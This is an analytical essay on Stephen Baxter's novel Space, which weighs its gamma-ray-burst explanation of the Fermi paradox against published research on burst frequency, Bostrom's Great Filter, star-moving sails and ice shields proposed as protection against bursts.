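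Science News' *Gamma-ray bursts may repeatedly wipe out life* reported in 2014 that sterilising bursts are more frequent near the centres of galaxies. Raul Jimenez and Tsvi Piran put the probability of a lethal burst at 95 per cent within 13,000 light-years of the Milky Way's centre, and below 50 per cent beyond about 33,000. Planets near the rim could therefore escape, whereas Malenfant's test requires that none do. The physicist John Cramer, writing in Analog in 2015, noted that long bursts, which come from collapsing massive stars, are more common in galaxies poor in elements heavier than helium. The Milky Way is rich in these elements, so it probably has fewer long bursts than Annis's average galaxy.

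Itzhak Shechtman, an Israeli theorist, put different values into Annis's calculation and found an interval 30 times as long as intelligence needs to evolve. Centauri Dreams' *A Further Look at Galactic Catastrophism* describes this criticism and quotes his second objection, that catastrophes rarely return life to zero. The end-Permian extinction killed 96 per cent of marine species and more than three quarters of vertebrate families, but life recovered.

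A reader there replied that Annis's argument doesn't require total sterilisation, because killing the large land animals would be enough to delay intelligence. It would, but the delay might be short. Small mammals survived the disaster that killed the dinosaurs, and humans evolved from them within 70 million years. If small mammals also survived a burst, evolution would have to repeat only the second of Annis's two 100-million-year stages. With a mean interval of 220 million years, 63 per cent of the gaps between bursts would be long enough for that. Baxter avoids this problem only by making his bursts far deadlier than the evidence supports.

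## The plan to stop the next burst, and the kind of Great Filter it implies

At the end of *Space*, the Gaijin and several other species try to break the cycle by preventing one of the collisions that cause it. They are building the sail at the core of the Galaxy where Malenfant ends up. The opening scene shows a gauzy sheet draped across crowded stars, with a neutron star cupped inside it. Malenfant wants to scream but has no mouth. He feels his fingers and toes clinging to the netting, but realises they are an illusion. He is in pain but triumphant, because he has solved Nemoto's puzzle and "we're fixing an unsatisfactory universe".

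According to TV Tropes, Malenfant has given up his humanity to become something like a computer program, refreshed repeatedly so that he can supervise the work for millions of years. The project needs him because humans are the only species in the novel that can devote themselves entirely to an idea.

In principle, a sail can move a star by reflecting most of its light in one direction. The recoil pushes the sail, which pulls the star along. If a neutron star shone as brightly as the Sun, a perfect mirror around half of it would change its speed by only about 7 metres per second in a million years. Neutron stars in a close pair orbit each other at hundreds of kilometres per second, so the builders have to start many millions of years before the collision.

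Only the builders' successors can benefit from the sail, because another collision will kill the builders first. The fan-written site TV Tropes adds that the sail was left over from an earlier cycle, but this is unconfirmed.

In the fan account of the epilogue, Madeleine Meacher wakes in a Gaijin habitat orbiting a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy, and finds that life has spread to many galaxies. The last line, reproduced on LibraryThing, leaves Malenfant's fate open: "She turned away, and went in search of Reid Malenfant." A Goodreads reviewer called the sail a "provisional solution" with a human toll.

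The hopeful ending creates a problem for the novel's answer to the Fermi paradox. If the earlier collision killed all the builders, there should be no Gaijin left to run a habitat. Perhaps somebody recreated them from records. But if some survived a reset, resets have exceptions and so fail Malenfant's test.

### Working for unknown successors

A project can continue across resets only if the unfinished work survives, a later species understands it, and that species is willing to carry on.

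The Saddle Point gateways are the novel's precedent for long-lasting technology. According to *Manifold* (2020), the blogger Wyrd Smythe's review of the trilogy, an ancient, unknown civilisation placed them around the Galaxy, and other species still use them. But each gateway has a limited supply of the linked matter it needs, and parts of the network have already shut down. A thin sail would be harder to preserve. A burst of gamma rays might do it little harm, but with nobody to steer or mend it for 100 million years, it would probably drift or tear.

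Even a wrecked sail could serve as a message. Astronomers who found the remains of a huge mirror beside a neutron star would look closely at the star. If they could calculate the star's orbit, they would discover the coming collision and could guess what the mirror was for.

Finding a species willing to continue the work may be harder. The builders will die before the sail does any good, and those who benefit can never do anything for them in return. Baxter's young species are mostly fighting over nearby stars, which is why the human capacity for faith matters so much to the plot.

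Suppose each of the three conditions has an even chance of being met in any one cycle. All three are then met in one cycle out of eight. Over five cycles, the chance that at least one species takes up the work is about 49 per cent. But if the collision the sail is meant to prevent comes at the end of the next cycle, only one attempt is possible, and the chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

The sail prevents only one collision, but that might be enough to end the cycle. If resets happen at random every 220 million years on average, preventing one gives the species then alive another 220 million years on average, more than twice Malenfant's upper figure for colonising the Galaxy. They could use that time to stop further collisions or to settle other galaxies.

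### A filter that lies ahead

Many species in *Space* complete the first eight of Hanson's nine steps, up to humanity's present stage, and fail during the last, the explosion of colonies. Hanson meant the sequence to end in "expanding lasting life", but Baxter's species expand without lasting.

In his 2008 essay "Where Are They?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a filter at this late stage would be bad news. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports that Bostrom hopes we find no life elsewhere. If the filter is behind us, humanity has already survived it. But each discovery of alien life would show that the steps leading up to that kind of life are fairly easy, which makes it more likely that the filter is still ahead. Complex life would be a worse find than simple life because it would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

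Suppose, as a simplification, that there is a single filter, equally likely to be the origin of life, the evolution of complex life, the evolution of intelligence, or something still ahead of us. The chance that it lies ahead is 25 per cent. Finding simple life that began independently of life on Earth would rule out the origin of life as the filter and raise that chance to 33 per cent. Finding complex life would raise it to 50 per cent. Finding the ruins of a starfaring civilisation would raise it to 100 per cent, since its builders would have passed every step that humanity has and then disappeared.

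In Baxter's novel, whose fourth part is called "Bad News From The Stars", the characters find such ruins all over the solar system. By Bostrom's reasoning, they should conclude that something destroys civilisations more advanced than their own, even before they learn what it is.

The next civilisation's estimated chance of survival depends on whether the earlier ones died separately or together. Suppose the characters find traces of 1,000 dead civilisations. A standard rule of thumb estimates the next one's chance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each of the 1,000 had a separate chance of surviving, the rule gives 1 in 1,002. But if 20 bursts killed them all, there have been only 20 independent failures, and the rule gives 1 in 22.

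A shared astronomical cause also gives the survivors a specific event to prevent. A collision between two neutron stars happens at a particular place and time, and any civilisation that prevents it saves the others too. If civilisations usually destroyed themselves instead, each new one would have to solve the problem again.

### Shields made of ice

The novel assumes that even starfaring civilisations can't protect themselves from a burst. Ćirković and Vukotić (2016), in *Long-Term Prospects*, argue that such civilisations could. They studied the question because their phase-transition model depends on advanced civilisations surviving the bursts, and nobody had worked out how. They consider protection at the source, near home, and somewhere in between.

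Stopping an explosion at its source requires interstellar travel and engineering on the scale of stars. A civilisation might remove matter from a massive star, because lighter stars live longer. Baxter's sail belongs in this category, which Ćirković and Vukotić consider far beyond humanity's reach for the foreseeable future.

People on Earth could shelter underground. The gamma rays would last less than 100 seconds, but a pulse of cosmic rays might continue for months or years and penetrate about 3 kilometres of rock. Few people could live that deep for so long, and shelters would not protect the ozone layer.

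Ćirković and Vukotić therefore prefer a shield in space between the Earth and the explosion. Engineers would break up an icy body from the Kuiper Belt, the region of small bodies beyond Neptune, and spread the pieces into a swarm. Electric and magnetic fields would hold the particles in place. The radius R of the body they need follows from

R³ = ¾ × S² × (−ln ε) / μ

Here S is the radius of the shield, ε is the fraction of radiation that gets through, and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs gamma rays. To let through just a tenth of the radiation, a shield twice as wide as the Earth would require a body with a radius of 25 to 34 kilometres, depending on the energy of the rays. Spread evenly over the shield, the ice would be 13 to 32 centimetres thick.

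Stronger protection needs surprisingly little extra ice, because each additional layer of the same thickness cuts the radiation by another factor of ten:

| Radiation let through | Average thickness of ice (cm) | Radius of icy body (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13–32 | 25–34 |
| 1 in 100 | 27–65 | 32–43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40–97 | 37–49 |
| 1 in 1 million | 81–195 | 46–62 |

Only the first row comes from Ćirković and Vukotić. The other rows use the same formula, which ignores rays that scatter inside the shield and still reach the Earth, so a real shield would need somewhat more ice. Even so, a burst much deadlier than any Ćirković and Vukotić consider would not require a much larger shield.

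They think a civilisation several decades to a century ahead of ours could build such a swarm without revolutionary technology. That is optimistic, since they have no detailed design for controlling it. The shield would also reduce cosmic rays only by a factor of a few. But the Galaxy's magnetic field significantly deflects ordinary cosmic rays after about 3,000 light-years, so a concentrated beam could hit a particular planet only if the burst were exceptionally close.

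The plan also requires engineers to predict accurately when the explosion will happen, how strong it will be and whether its beam will hit them. Astronomers can't yet predict when a particular massive star will explode. Collisions between neutron stars should be easier to predict, because the pairs spiral together in a regular way as they lose energy to gravitational waves. The Gaijin already know that one collision will come before they can finish the sail, so they seem to have much of the forecast they need.

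### Are Baxter's species too young?

The best defence of the novel is that every civilisation in it has arisen since the last reset, so nobody has had time to become advanced enough. This works for a species like present-day humanity, which could do almost nothing about a nearby burst, but much less well for species that already travel between stars. Suppose a civilisation needs 1,000 years after its first spaceflight to learn how to build shields, ten times the upper estimate of Ćirković and Vukotić. If bursts come every 220 million years on average, the chance of one arriving in those 1,000 years is about 1 in 220,000. A burst could hit a few species before they learn to build shields, but hardly all of them in every cycle.

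The sail makes the assumption even harder to accept. A coalition that can build a structure around a neutron star and maintain it for millions of years should be able to break up a few icy bodies, which is a much easier task, but Baxter's characters apparently cannot.

Many of the alien species wouldn't need a shield. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) notes that a reasonably close burst is deadliest through its effects on the atmosphere. The Gaijin are iron-based and work in the asteroid belt, so they have no ozone layer to lose. The paper also concludes that bursts probably contribute little to solving the Fermi paradox.

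The Moon base in the novel's first chapter, where children study under cherry trees ten metres below the surface, would also be fairly safe. By Ćirković and Vukotić's figures, about 19 centimetres of granite absorbs 90% of gamma rays at the higher energy they consider. Lunar soil is looser than granite, but ten metres of it would still stop nearly all of them.

The Saddle Point gateways offer another way to escape. A traveller exists only as information during a journey, so someone sent to a star 50 light-years away has no body to injure for 50 years. With a good enough forecast, people could leave before the burst and arrive long after the radiation had passed, provided that the receiving gateway survived.

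War is a better explanation for why some species remain unprotected. Civilisations fighting for territory may neglect a danger millions of years away, or destroy each other's shields. But survival then depends on local decisions again, and a species could survive through a single peaceful or well-hidden colony. To rule that out, Baxter's bursts would have to reach buried settlements too.
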